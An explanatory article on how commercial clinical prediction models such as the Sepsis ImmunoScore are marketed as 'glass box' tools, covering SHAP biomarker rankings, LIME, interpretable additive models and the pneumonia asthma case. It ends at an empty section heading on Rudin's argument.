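# Explainability claims for commercial clinical prediction models: what "glass box" displays and biomarker rankings tell clinicians

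## What is being claimed when a clinical prediction model is called a "glass box"?

A clinical prediction model is software that uses a patient's data to estimate the chance that the patient has a condition now or will develop it within a stated time. Hospitals use these models to catch sepsis early, to spot patients who are getting worse, and to identify those likely to be readmitted soon after discharge. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive AI tied to their electronic health records, up from 66% in 2023, according to federal figures cited in *What is Clinical Intelligence Software and is it Ready for Clinical Reality?*, a page by Etiometry, which sells risk indices for intensive care.

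Several of these products show a second output next to the risk score, typically a list of the patient's measurements ordered by how much each one moved the score. The companies offer this output as a reason to trust the software, which they call transparent, explainable, "not a black box" or a "glass box". "Glass box" has a fairly exact meaning in machine learning research and a much looser one in sales material, and a clinician looking at the screen cannot easily tell which meaning applies.

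### One patient, one score

A 70-year-old comes into an emergency department feverish and breathing fast. The physician suspects an infection and orders a blood culture. The hospital runs Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, software that estimates the chance that the patient has sepsis (organ damage caused by the body's own response to an infection) or will have it within 24 hours. It uses up to 22 inputs, including age, vital signs such as respiratory rate and blood pressure, and blood test results. It returns a risk score and places the patient in one of four risk categories, from low to very high.

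Each input is a *feature*. Some features are *biomarkers*, measurable biological signs of a disease or a bodily process. An example is procalcitonin, a protein whose level in the blood tends to rise in bacterial infection. A *biomarker ranking* lists features in order of how much each is said to have moved the model's output. Despite the name, it usually mixes blood levels with features such as age and blood pressure.

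AUROC and calibration describe how good the score is, and neither has anything to do with explanation. The AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, report an AUROC of 0.81 for the ImmunoScore at hospitals that had no part in building it, so the septic patient gets the higher score in about 81 of 100 such pairs. Random guessing would give about 50. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should turn out to have sepsis. A model can have a good AUROC and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every predicted risk from a well-calibrated model would leave the order of the patients and the AUROC unchanged, but the predicted risks would then be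 half what they should be.

A physician may want more than an accurate, well-calibrated number partly because the score has to be weighed against everything else, and a bare number is hard to weigh. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the ImmunoScore in an order dated 2 April 2024, and the regulatory description of this type of software rules out using it as the sole determining factor in judging whether a patient has sepsis (reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics in *Sepsis ImmunoScore*). In an earlier interview study by Tonekaboni and colleagues, quoted in *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025), a junior clinician said roughly that one can use a number without understanding it, but it will count for less in the decision.

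A *local explanation* accounts for one patient's score, for instance by listing what raised a 70-year-old's risk, while a *global explanation* accounts for the model's behaviour over many patients. Bhargava and colleagues give a global ranking for the ImmunoScore, with procalcitonin first, followed by respiratory rate and systolic blood pressure. White blood cell count, a familiar sign of infection, comes last of the 22. Because this ranking is an average, white cell count could still be near the top of the local list for an unusual patient. According to Bakumenko and colleagues, clinicians expect both kinds of explanation.

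### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

*An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (2020) defines a black box as an opaque model whose internals the observer either does not know or knows but cannot understand. A model can therefore be a black box because it is secret or because it is too complex, and publishing the code removes only the secrecy. The ImmunoScore is a random forest, which combines the outputs of a large number of decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of questions about the features, such as whether procalcitonin is above a certain level or the patient is over a certain age. A person can read one tree, but nobody can keep hundreds in mind and say how they will combine for a given patient.

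*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) presents a free software package from Microsoft that sorts its methods into two groups. "Glassbox" models are designed to be interpretable, meaning that people can read them directly, and include linear models, lists of rules and generalized additive models. "Blackbox explainability techniques" are applied to existing systems. In this vocabulary, "glassbox" describes the model itself, so a model does not become a glassbox when someone adds an explanation to it.

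The package's showpiece is the Explainable Boosting Machine, a type of generalized additive model. In its simplest form such a model computes

g(risk) = b + f₁(age) + f₂(respiratory rate) + f₃(procalcitonin) + …

where b is a fixed starting value, each f is a curve that anyone can plot and inspect, and g puts the risk on a scale where the contributions can simply add up. To explain one patient's score, the software reads off the terms. Those terms *are* the calculation, so no second method stands between the model and the explanation. *InterpretML*'s GitHub page accordingly describes the explanations as exact, in contrast to random forests and boosted trees, and adds that domain experts can edit the model. A physician who finds a curve that makes no medical sense can have it changed, and the predictions change with it. The narrow usage is still alive: *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*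 (2025) calls the same type of model "glassbox" and gives the same reason, that its predictions are a plain sum of feature contributions.

The alternative is a *post-hoc explanation*, in which a second method explains the output of a model that has already been built. University of Washington's *Transparency in medical AI systems is vital, UW researchers say* (2025) uses a bank loan to illustrate the most common kind, feature attribution. A black-box model would show the applicant only the loan decision, whereas feature attribution traces the decision back to the inputs. For the ImmunoScore, Bhargava and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides the difference between a patient's score and a baseline score among the features.

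*InterpretML*'s list of techniques, included in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, labels decision trees and logistic regression "glassbox model" and SHAP "blackbox explainer". Rich Caruana, one of the package's four creators, names random forests among the black-box models in a conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. In this technical usage, the ImmunoScore is a black box with an explainer attached. That doesn't make it inaccurate, and a good explainer may well be informative. But anyone can confirm by inspection that an additive model's explanation matches its calculation, whereas the match between a forest and a ranking has to be tested.

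The type of model also affects whether clinicians get what they asked for. An intensive care clinician in the Tonekaboni interviews, quoted by Bakumenko and colleagues, "would want to know the equation to know what the weights are". An additive model can satisfy that clinician, although it may show curves instead of single weights for some variables. A ranking attached to a random forest cannot, because the forest contains no equation of that form. The numbers displayed in the ranking describe one patient's score and may differ for another patient with the same procalcitonin level.

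### What the vendors promise

Prenosis announced its FDA authorisation in April 2024. According to the version printed in the laboratory trade magazine CLP, the display "reveals how each of the individual patient's parameters was used" to calculate the score, and this "transparent look into the model" is critical to building clinicians' trust. Klemovitch (2024) reported the announcement in nearly the same words. Roche, which distributes the product through its own platform, is a little more careful. Its *navify Algorithms, Sepsis ImmunoScore by Prenosis* promises "insights into the model calculations", which could be true of almost any summary. Read literally, Prenosis's wording would require the display to trace the patient through every tree in the forest, which a list of 22 contributions does not do.

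Bayesian Health, a Johns Hopkins spin-out that sells a rival sepsis monitor, said in its launch release (2021) that "context and transparency with each clinical signal builds confidence". Its founder and chief executive, Suchi Saria, went further in Healthcare Innovation's *Johns Hopkins Spin-Out Offers AI-Based Clinical Decision Support*. She said that an alert should be transparent and not a black box, and that clinicians who can see the indicators will find it "very easy" to know the next step. That last claim is about treatment, but a clinician who knows that a fast heart rate raised an alarm does not obviously know whether to give fluids, start antibiotics or look for a bleed.

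Etiometry puts its intensive care indices under the heading "The Opposite of a Black Box". Its page contrasts black-box scores with "adjunctive AI", which "supplements clinician judgment and shows its reasoning". These are separate properties, because even a completely opaque model is adjunctive if clinicians use it alongside their own judgement. The page describes indices built on established physiologic parameters and published thresholds, but it doesn't name the type of model or the method that picks out the driving inputs, so a buyer could not tell from it which kind of glass box Etiometry is offering. To its credit, the page also mentions a systematic review in which the effect of explanations on trust depended on how the developers presented them.

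Vendors describe readmission models in similar language. A 2021 press release from ClosedLoop, which had just won a federal competition for predicting health outcomes, said that each of its forecasts "explains precisely how they [the key variables] contribute to a patient's specific risk". ClosedLoop's *Predicting Hospital Readmissions*, a listing for its 30-day readmission model, advertises "Precise & Explainable Predictions". The model's inputs include the patient's number of emergency visits and total medical costs over the previous three months. High past costs can raise the model's *estimate*, but it is much less clear that they contribute to the patient's *risk* in the way heart failure does. Health IT Answers' *The Smart Buyer's Guide*, which covers sepsis software, also treats an explanation of the model as an explanation of the patient's risk. It recommends products with SHAP values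 or similar, and says the product should answer the question "Why is this patient at risk?", but SHAP values explain only why the model gave the patient a particular score.

Some companies use "glass box" even more broadly. RAAPID sells software that finds diagnoses in patient records so that health insurers can document how sick their members are. Microsoft's *From black box to "glass box"* reports that RAAPID calls its system a glass box because each diagnosis links to the passage in the chart that supports it. These links are useful to an auditor, who can check each diagnosis against the chart, but they have little to do with a readable formula or a ranking of the features behind a risk score. The article appears on Microsoft's blog, although Microsoft's own researchers use "glassbox" in the narrow sense. *From Black Box to Glass Box*, by the clinical AI vendor Aidoc, treats transparency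 as "a Competitive Strategy" and a matter of institutional trust.

"Transparency" can also mean documentation. The University of Washington researchers describe regulators' efforts to make developers state a medical AI system's purpose clearly. Etiometry argues that FDA clearance requires some transparency because a cleared algorithm must have documented uses and validated performance data. Hospitals need these documents, but they would be equally available for a model that nobody could explain.

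### Four tests

Prenosis claims in its announcement that the display shows how the score was produced, that seeing this builds trust and intuition, that trust creates a partnership between clinician and AI, and that this partnership leads to faster treatment decisions and better outcomes. Each claim could be true or false separately, so it helps to treat them as separate questions that different kinds of evidence can answer.

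An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model computes. Bakumenko and colleagues describe two ways to check it. In a deletion test, the researcher removes or masks the features that the explanation ranks highest. If the explanation is faithful, the prediction should change substantially. In a sanity check, the researcher alters the model itself and concludes that the explanations are not faithful if they stay the same.

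*Is it repeatable?* Repeatability is how little an output changes when someone measures or processes the same patient again. Bakumenko and colleagues use "stability" for a similar property, and consider an explanation method unreliable if it gives drastically different attributions to nearly identical patients. In the phrases above, the vendors all assume repeatability without mentioning it. A ranking that changed with every new blood draw, for example, would be no basis for "intuition".

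When a "glass box" model ranks procalcitonin first, the ranking describes the model's calculation. A physician may take it to mean that the patient's infection is bacterial, or that procalcitonin is the marker to watch during treatment, but the ranking alone supports neither conclusion.

Showing that an explanation improves decisions or outcomes requires comparing clinicians who see both the score and the explanation with clinicians who see only the score, because any improvement might come from the score alone.

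A developer can test faithfulness and repeatability with only the model and a dataset. Testing the other two requires clinicians and eventually patients, which is presumably one reason that evidence takes longer to produce. Bakumenko and colleagues state that the checks a team can run beforehand do not replace user studies of whether explanations are usable and useful in practice.

A model can pass the desk tests and still fail the bedside ones. Some sepsis models use clinicians' own actions as features, including the device that Bayesian Health (2026) announced in May 2026 as newly FDA-cleared. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* lists procedures, medications and consult orders among the device's inputs, along with vital signs and laboratory results. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a model of this kind starts from a baseline risk of 10% and adds each feature's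 contribution. A physician examines a patient, suspects sepsis and orders an antibiotic. The model's estimate rises to 30%, and the display attributes 12 percentage points of the increase to the antibiotic order, 5 to respiratory rate and 3 to age.

The explanation is faithful to the model, since removing the antibiotic order lowers the estimate from 30% to 18%, exactly as the display implies. It is also repeatable, because the same record always produces the same list. The model could even be a glass box in the strict sense, an additive formula with every term visible. But the top-ranked item, the order, reflects the physician's own suspicion. A physician who takes the 30% as independent support for the diagnosis therefore counts the same evidence twice, and a colleague on the next shift, who never saw the first examination, is even more likely to do so. The explanation also doesn't help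 the physician decide whether to give the antibiotic, because it has already been ordered.

How often this would happen with a real product depends on when the score appears. Bayesian Health says that its monitor flags sepsis before clinicians suspect it, and those patients would have no sepsis treatment order for the model to use. If a physician had already ordered treatment, the display would still describe the model accurately but would add almost no information about the patient.

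## How is a biomarker ranking calculated, and what does it say?

An additive model has a term for each input's contribution, but a random forest such as the Sepsis ImmunoScore does not, so its developers have to choose a rule for dividing the score among the inputs. The usual rule comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a formula for sharing a team's winnings among players who contribute unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the formula to model outputs, with the inputs as players, and called the results SHAP values. Lee reports in *Explainable, Transparent, and Trustworthy AI for Biomedicine* that the 2017 paper has been cited more than 50,000 times.

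### Dividing one patient's score

Imagine that the software learns a patient's measurements one at a time, and that someone notes how far the model's estimate moves at each step. The size of each move depends on what the software already knew, so procalcitonin may count for more or less depending on when it arrives. Shapley's solution is to go through every possible order and take the average. The SHAP value of feature i is

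φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum Σ runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, including the empty set. The other symbols are:

- n is the number of features in the model, and |S| is the number in the set S.
- v(S) is the model's average output when the software knows only the features in S. When S is empty, v(S) is the baseline.
- S ∪ {i} is the set S with feature i added, so the right-hand bracket is the change in the estimate when the software learns i.
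- The exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! = 1). The left-hand bracket works out as the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

An invented model has two features, procalcitonin and respiratory rate, and a baseline risk of 10%. It estimates a risk of 30% from high procalcitonin alone, 20% from a high respiratory rate alone, and 60% from both. The two features can be added in two orders, each with a weight of one half.

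| Order | Procalcitonin adds | Respiratory rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Procalcitonin first | 20 points (10% to 30%) | 30 points (30% to 60%) |
| Respiratory rate first | 40 points (20% to 60%) | 10 points (10% to 20%) |
| Average (SHAP value) | 30 points | 20 points |

The two SHAP values add up to 50 points, the same as the rise from 10% to 60%. The averaging matters because a single order can reverse the ranking. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) criticises an older method that follows only the order of the questions in a tree. If the first question were about procalcitonin, that method would give procalcitonin 20 points and respiratory rate 30, so respiratory rate would rank first.

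Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, only Shapley's has all three of these properties: the contributions add up to the model's output, a missing feature contributes zero, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. This is a strong argument for Shapley's formula once everyone agrees on v(S), but it doesn't determine how to calculate v(S).

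The number of calculations also grows quickly with the number of features. A model with 22 features has more than four million possible sets S and over a billion trillion orders. General-purpose versions of SHAP therefore estimate the values from a random sample of sets. For tree-based models, Lundberg and colleagues found a faster way to compute the exact values.

### The interaction disappears

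In the example, high procalcitonin alone raises the estimate by 20 points, and a high respiratory rate alone raises it by 10. The other 20 of the 50 points appear only when the patient has both, which statisticians call an interaction. Shapley's formula gives half of the interaction to each feature, so the display shows bars of 30 and 20 without showing that the two findings reinforce each other.

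A different model might always add 30 points for high procalcitonin and 20 for high respiratory rate, regardless of the other inputs. Its bars would be identical to the first model's. But if a nurse discovered that the respiratory rate was a recording error and deleted it, the estimate would drop from 60% to 30% in the model with the interaction, and from 60% to 40% in the model without it. The 20-point bar matches the drop only in the model without the interaction.

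Lundberg and colleagues make the same point with real data. In their model of chronic kidney disease, a high white blood cell count raised the predicted risk more when blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys clear, was also high. One number per feature cannot show this. They propose *SHAP interaction values*, which separate each feature's own effect from the joint effect of each pair. In the example above, the separate effects would be 20 and 10, and the joint effect would be 20. With 22 features, though, there would be 22 separate effects and 231 joint effects, which is probably too much for a busy emergency department.

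Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, looked for interactions between features in a forest model of falls among 245,614 Scottish patients aged over 50. The ordinary ranking did not reveal the interactions, so they had to split the patients into groups and compare SHAP values between the groups. They found 221 interactions this way. Adding these to a conventional risk model raised its C-index (a relative of the AUROC for events that happen over time) from 0.805 to 0.811, a small gain over a whole population. The interactions could matter more for individuals, since the contributions of some features, such as antipsychotic drugs and a history of stroke, tended to point in opposite directions in patients under and over 65.

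### From bars to a ranking

Once the software has a SHAP value for every feature, it ranks the features by the size of their values, ignoring the sign, and usually shows the direction by colour. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with a 15% risk against an average of 10%. Age contributes +2 points, blood pressure +4 and current medications −1, so the ranking is blood pressure, age, medications. The three values sum to +5, the difference between the patient's risk and the average.

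To rank features globally, the analyst drops the minus signs from each feature's SHAP values, then adds up or averages the values over many patients. Both methods give the same order. If the signs were kept, a feature that added 10 points for half of the patients and subtracted 10 for the other half would score zero. Dropping the signs also means that the global ranking does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

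White cell count comes last in the ImmunoScore's global ranking, but it can still come near the top for one patient, also because the global ranking is an average. Suppose white cell count contributes 40 points for one patient in 100 and nothing for the rest, while age contributes 2 points, up or down, for everyone. White cell count averages 0.4 points and age averages 2, so age ranks well above it, even though white cell count contributes 20 times as much as age for that one patient. Lundberg and colleagues saw this pattern in a model of mortality, where some medical tests with low global importance were extremely important for a few people.

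Whoever makes the plot also chooses how many features to list. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, a review of models that use information such as diet and exercise, found that published SHAP plots show between 6 and 50 features, most often 20. The omitted features still contributed to the score, so the visible bars no longer add up to it.

Padmanabhan and colleagues note that the bars in a SHAP plot may measure either probabilities or log-odds, a scale often used in statistical models. On the log-odds scale, a bar of length 1 raises a patient's predicted probability from 10% to about 23%, or from 50% to about 73%. If a display doesn't label its units, readers may assume the bars show percentage points.

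### Compared with whom?

Each SHAP value is one feature's share of the difference between a patient's prediction and a baseline, so it depends on the baseline. Lundberg and Lee use the model's average prediction, which depends on the group of patients someone chooses to average over.

In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is usually its weight multiplied by the patient's value minus the comparison group's average, so it depends on which group the developers choose. Suppose a model adds half a percentage point of risk for each extra breath per minute, and a patient takes 24. If the comparison group averages 18 breaths, the SHAP value for respiratory rate is +3 points. If the developers instead use intensive care patients who average 26, it is −1. The patient, the model and the final score are the same in both cases, but fast breathing now appears to *lower* the risk. If a patient's rate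 equals the group's average, the display shows no bar for respiratory rate, however heavily the model relies on it.

Padmanabhan and colleagues explain a random forest's prediction of coronary artery disease for Patient 22. The SHAP values sum to −0.19, or 19 percentage points, which they describe as roughly 36% below the "average" patient. Both figures can be right only if the average predicted risk in their data is about 53%, which puts Patient 22's risk at about 34%. The bars point downward on balance because that risk is below average, so a clinician who took them to mean the risk was low would be misreading them.

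### What to do about absent features

The formula requires v(S), the output when only the features in S are known. Most models cannot compute this directly. For example, a forest built on 22 inputs requires all 22. The software therefore has to replace the missing values with values from other patients and average the results, and there are two main ways to do this.

*Interventional* SHAP draws the missing values from the whole comparison group, while *observational* SHAP draws them only from patients who match this one on the known features. The two methods give the same answers when the features are unrelated to each other, but biomarkers of infection are usually related, so the answers can differ.

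Suppose a model uses only C-reactive protein (CRP), another blood protein that rises with inflammation. It predicts a risk of 50% when CRP is high and 10% when CRP is low. Half of all patients have a high CRP, so the baseline is 30%. The patient's record also includes procalcitonin, which is always high when CRP is high and low when CRP is low, but the model does not use it. For a patient with high levels of both, the calculation is as follows.

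| What the software knows | Interventional SHAP | Observational SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 30% |
| CRP is high | 50% | 50% |
| Procalcitonin is high | 30% | 50% |
| Both are high | 50% | 50% |
| **SHAP value of CRP** | **20 points** | **10 points** |
| **SHAP value of procalcitonin** | **0 points** | **10 points** |

The third row accounts for the difference between the two methods. Interventional SHAP fills in CRP from all patients, half of whom have high CRP and half low, so knowing procalcitonin leaves the estimate at 30%. Observational SHAP fills in CRP only from patients with high procalcitonin, all of whom have high CRP, so the estimate rises to 50%.

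Both columns are computed correctly. Interventional SHAP shows which inputs the model uses, in this case only CRP. Observational SHAP shows which measurements carry information about what the model will predict, and the two markers are interchangeable for that purpose.

Researchers disagree about whether both questions are legitimate. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use an abstract version of this example to argue that only the interventional answer explains a model, since a feature that the model ignores should get no credit. They support the argument with experiments on linear models, in which observational values were further from the correct ones. The experiments add less support than they seem to, because the "correct" value is each feature's weight multiplied by its distance from the average, which for a linear model is the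 interventional value.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice between interventional and observational rankings depends on the purpose, and their experiments test usefulness more directly. They trained a model of loan defaults and then, for each applicant, set the top-ranked features to average values one by one. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster, so it is the better guide for someone who wants to change this model's prediction. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking identified more of the 40, because it spread credit to related genes that the model had happened to leave out.

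Chen and colleagues also recreated the CRP situation with real data. They trained a model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey records from 25,535 people. Observational SHAP assigned importance to body mass index, which was not in the model. A clinician who saw a bar for body mass index would naturally but wrongly conclude that the software had used it.

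The weakness of interventional SHAP is that it runs the model on patients who could not exist. In the example above, it pairs a high procalcitonin with a low CRP, a combination no patient has. For a forest with many related inputs, some of the averages will come from combinations absent from its training data, where its output means little.

A third variant adds assumptions about cause and effect. For simple linear models, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows that this variant matches interventional SHAP when a common cause drives both features, and observational SHAP when each feature influences the other. If infection raises both CRP and procalcitonin, it would give the 20 and the 0. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice of variant a source of controversy.

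Hospitals face a practical difficulty because both calculations are called SHAP. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values in the observational way but approximate them by treating the features as independent, which amounts to the interventional way. The 2019 software for trees estimated the observational version by default and offered independence as an option, and Janzing and colleagues report that its developers later changed this. Saying that a display uses SHAP therefore doesn't fully describe how its ranking was calculated. When blood markers rise and fall together, the choice of calculation can determine whether procalcitonin shares the top of the list or gets no bar.

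### Other ways to explain a prediction

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), also explains one patient's score. It makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, runs each through the model, and fits a linear formula to the results, counting the copies most like the real patient more heavily. The weights in that formula are the explanation, and the user limits how many features it includes. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is strongly non-linear even near this patient, there may be no linear formula that represents it faithfully. They suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user, which seems sensible to ask of any vendor. Unlike SHAP values, LIME's weights do not have to add up to the difference between the score and a baseline.

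Padmanabhan and colleagues ran both SHAP and LIME on Patient 22. In SHAP, chest pain type made the largest downward contribution, at −0.15. In LIME, it contributed only −0.02, and the largest downward contribution came from the absence of angina during exercise, at −0.13. Both methods gave the slope of one segment of the heart tracing a sizeable upward contribution (+0.14 and +0.19). A cardiologist would probably explain this patient's prediction differently depending on which plot they saw.

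*Permutation importance* is a global method. The analyst shuffles one feature's values, such as procalcitonin levels, among the patients and measures how much worse the predictions become. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) expresses the result as the error after shuffling divided by the error before. A ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature, and 2 means that the error doubles. In the CRP example, if the predicted risks are well calibrated, shuffling CRP raises the average squared error from 0.17 to 0.25, a ratio of about 1.5. Shuffling procalcitonin gives a ratio of 1. The method does not show the direction of a feature's effect or give information about any single patient.

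A ranking also describes only the model it was calculated from. Another model that used procalcitonin and left out CRP would be just as accurate, but its ranking would be reversed. For this reason, Fisher and colleagues recommend reporting the range of a feature's importance across all models that predict about equally well. Here, procalcitonin's importance would range from none to the highest in the model, so one model's ranking establishes little about the marker itself. The same caution applies to a global SHAP ranking.

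A *counterfactual explanation* is an alternative to a ranking. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) defines it as a statement that the model gave one score because certain inputs had certain values, and would have given another score if those inputs had been different and everything else the same. An example for the CRP model is "The risk is 50%. Had CRP been low, it would have been 10%." Clinicians may find this easier to follow than a set of bars, but a model with 22 inputs usually allows many such statements, and the display's designer has to choose one or a few. The hypothetical patient may also be unrealistic, for example with a low CRP but a high procalcitonin. The statement describes only the model's output, so it does not imply that lowering a patient's CRP would prevent sepsis.

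These methods measure different things, so their rankings need not match. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance on one diabetes dataset. The highest correlation between any two rankings was 0.11, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. That is surprisingly low, because most methods ought to rank a feature near the bottom if the model barely uses it. One dataset cannot show how typical this result is, but it is a reason to check which method produced a ranking before comparing it with another.

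### What published models use

Several reviews have counted the explanation methods in published clinical models. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (Dong, Ke and colleagues, 2026) covers predictions of what happens after surgery, and *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) covers sepsis in intensive care. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* and *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* give counts for their own fields. The table also includes the lifestyle review mentioned above. A dash means the review gives no separate count.

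| Review | Studies | With any explanation | SHAP | LIME | Counterfactual | Other importance rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues (surgery) | 190 | 56 (29%) | 26 | – | – | 29 |
| Mazza and colleagues (sepsis) | 75 | 64 (85%) | most frequent | – | – | – |
| *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* | 121 | 61 (50%) | 9 | 1 | 3 | 45 |
| *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* | 169 | 16 (9%) | 7 | 2 | – | 1 |
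| *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* | 65 | 22 (34%) | 21 | 1 | – | – |

SHAP is the most common method in most of these fields, and LIME and counterfactuals are rare. Permutation importance is harder to count because reviews often group it under "feature importance". In the surgical models, only 3 of the 29 other rankings came from shuffling or removing features. Another 16 came from measuring, while building the trees, how cleanly each feature separates patients with and without the outcome, and 10 came from the weights in linear models.

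The share of studies with any explanation ranges from 9% to 85% across the reviews, too widely to give a single figure for clinical AI. The reviews also cover different years, with Dong and colleagues searching up to June 2023 and Mazza and colleagues up to April 2026. All of them count research papers, few of which lead to a product. Mazza and colleagues add that the explanations in sepsis studies are usually post hoc global rankings and seldom explain an individual patient's score. Researchers therefore have much more experience with averaged rankings than with the kind of display that vendors show clinicians.

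### Reading one bar aloud

To describe a SHAP bar correctly, a clinician has to mention the model, the comparison group and the fact that the number is one feature's share of the difference between the patient's estimated risk and the group's average estimate. The clinician should also refer to the estimate, not the patient's actual risk. In the two-feature example, a clinician could accurately say of the procalcitonin bar, "The model estimates this patient's risk at 60%, compared with an average of 10% for its reference patients, and SHAP assigns 30 of those 50 extra points to the procalcitonin result."

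## Are models built to be readable easier to understand?

A hospital doesn't need SHAP values if it chooses a model whose formula already divides the score among the inputs. The simplest kind is a points score, and medicine has hundreds of them. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues, 2025) describes one, the Johns Hopkins Fall Risk Assessment Tool. Once a shift, a nurse scores the patient in seven categories, such as mobility and medication, and adds up the points. For example, patients get 1 point for being aged 60 to 69 and 2 for being aged 70 to 79. The nurse can check the total on paper. Cut-offs at 6 and 13 points separate low, moderate and high risk.

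### From points to curves

A points score is close to a rounded-off *logistic regression*, which computes

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where p is the patient's risk, b is a starting value, each x is a feature and each w is that feature's weight. The left-hand side is the log-odds scale. *Cox regression* uses the same kind of sum for events that happen over time. It multiplies a baseline rate by exp(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …), so a weight of 0.69 for a previous stroke would roughly double a patient's rate of falling.

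In their basic form, both models give each feature a single weight. Ten extra years then add the same amount to the sum at 30 as at 80, which is rarely true in medicine. The generalized additive model, introduced earlier as a "glassbox", replaces each weight with a curve. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, also add terms for selected pairs of features:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

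Here β₀ is the starting value, each fⱼ is the curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is the joint effect of two features, which software can draw as a heat map. The Explainable Boosting Machine, a later version of this model, builds the curves from many small decision trees, so they can follow bends and jumps in the data.

Caruana and colleagues fitted their model to pneumonia patients' records to predict who would die. To read its age curve, a clinician finds the patient's age on the horizontal axis, reads off the curve's height, and adds that to the starting value of about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death.

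| Age | Height of the curve | Risk if every other term is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | −0.27 | 7.8% |
| 70 | 0 | 10.0% |
| 82 | +0.20 | 12.0% |
| 86 | +0.35 | 13.6% |

The curve also jumps at 67 and 86 and drops after 100, which a straight line would hide. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the first jump reflects retirement and changes in health insurance, and that the drop is an error caused by having so few patients that old. The heart rate curve is flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, but the dataset records no patients in that range because whoever prepared it entered normal heart rates as zero. The curves show exactly what the model computes, but a reader also needs to know how many patients each part is based on.

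### The asthma rule

The pneumonia data came from a project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could help decide whom to admit. Hospitals would admit patients with a high risk of death and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

The project was also testing a system that learned readable rules. It was less accurate than the networks, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Caruana recalls in his AAAS conference abstract that this seemed odd even without medical training, so the team asked the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real, because patients with asthma who developed pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so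 well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

The rule described past patients correctly, but using it to decide whom to admit would have been dangerous. A hospital that followed it might have sent people with asthma home without the treatment that had been keeping such patients alive.

The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The team knew several ways to correct it, but rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see its negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

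Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues' additive model showed the asthma pattern again in data from 14,199 patients. It also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed.

Doctors could read the direction of these effects from the model, but not the reason for them. Its 46 features covered the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. None of them recorded intensive care, so the formula could not show why asthma looked protective, and doctors had to supply the explanation. Caruana and colleagues suspect a similar cause for lung disease and chest pain, and recommend investigating before anyone edits the model. Whoever edits it also has to choose the corrected value, and the data are little help if nearly all the patients with asthma received intensive treatment.

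Whether the model needs correcting depends on its use. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2022) describes the original version as correct for insurers, who want to predict deaths under the care patients normally get. But it needs repair before a doctor uses it to decide on treatment.

If SHAP had existed at the time, a SHAP plot of the neural network would probably also have shown a downward bar for asthma. The additive model's clearer advantage is that people can repair it. Deleting the asthma curve and any pairwise terms that include asthma stops the model from using that feature at all, whereas a neural network has no separate asthma term to delete.

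### Rudin's argument

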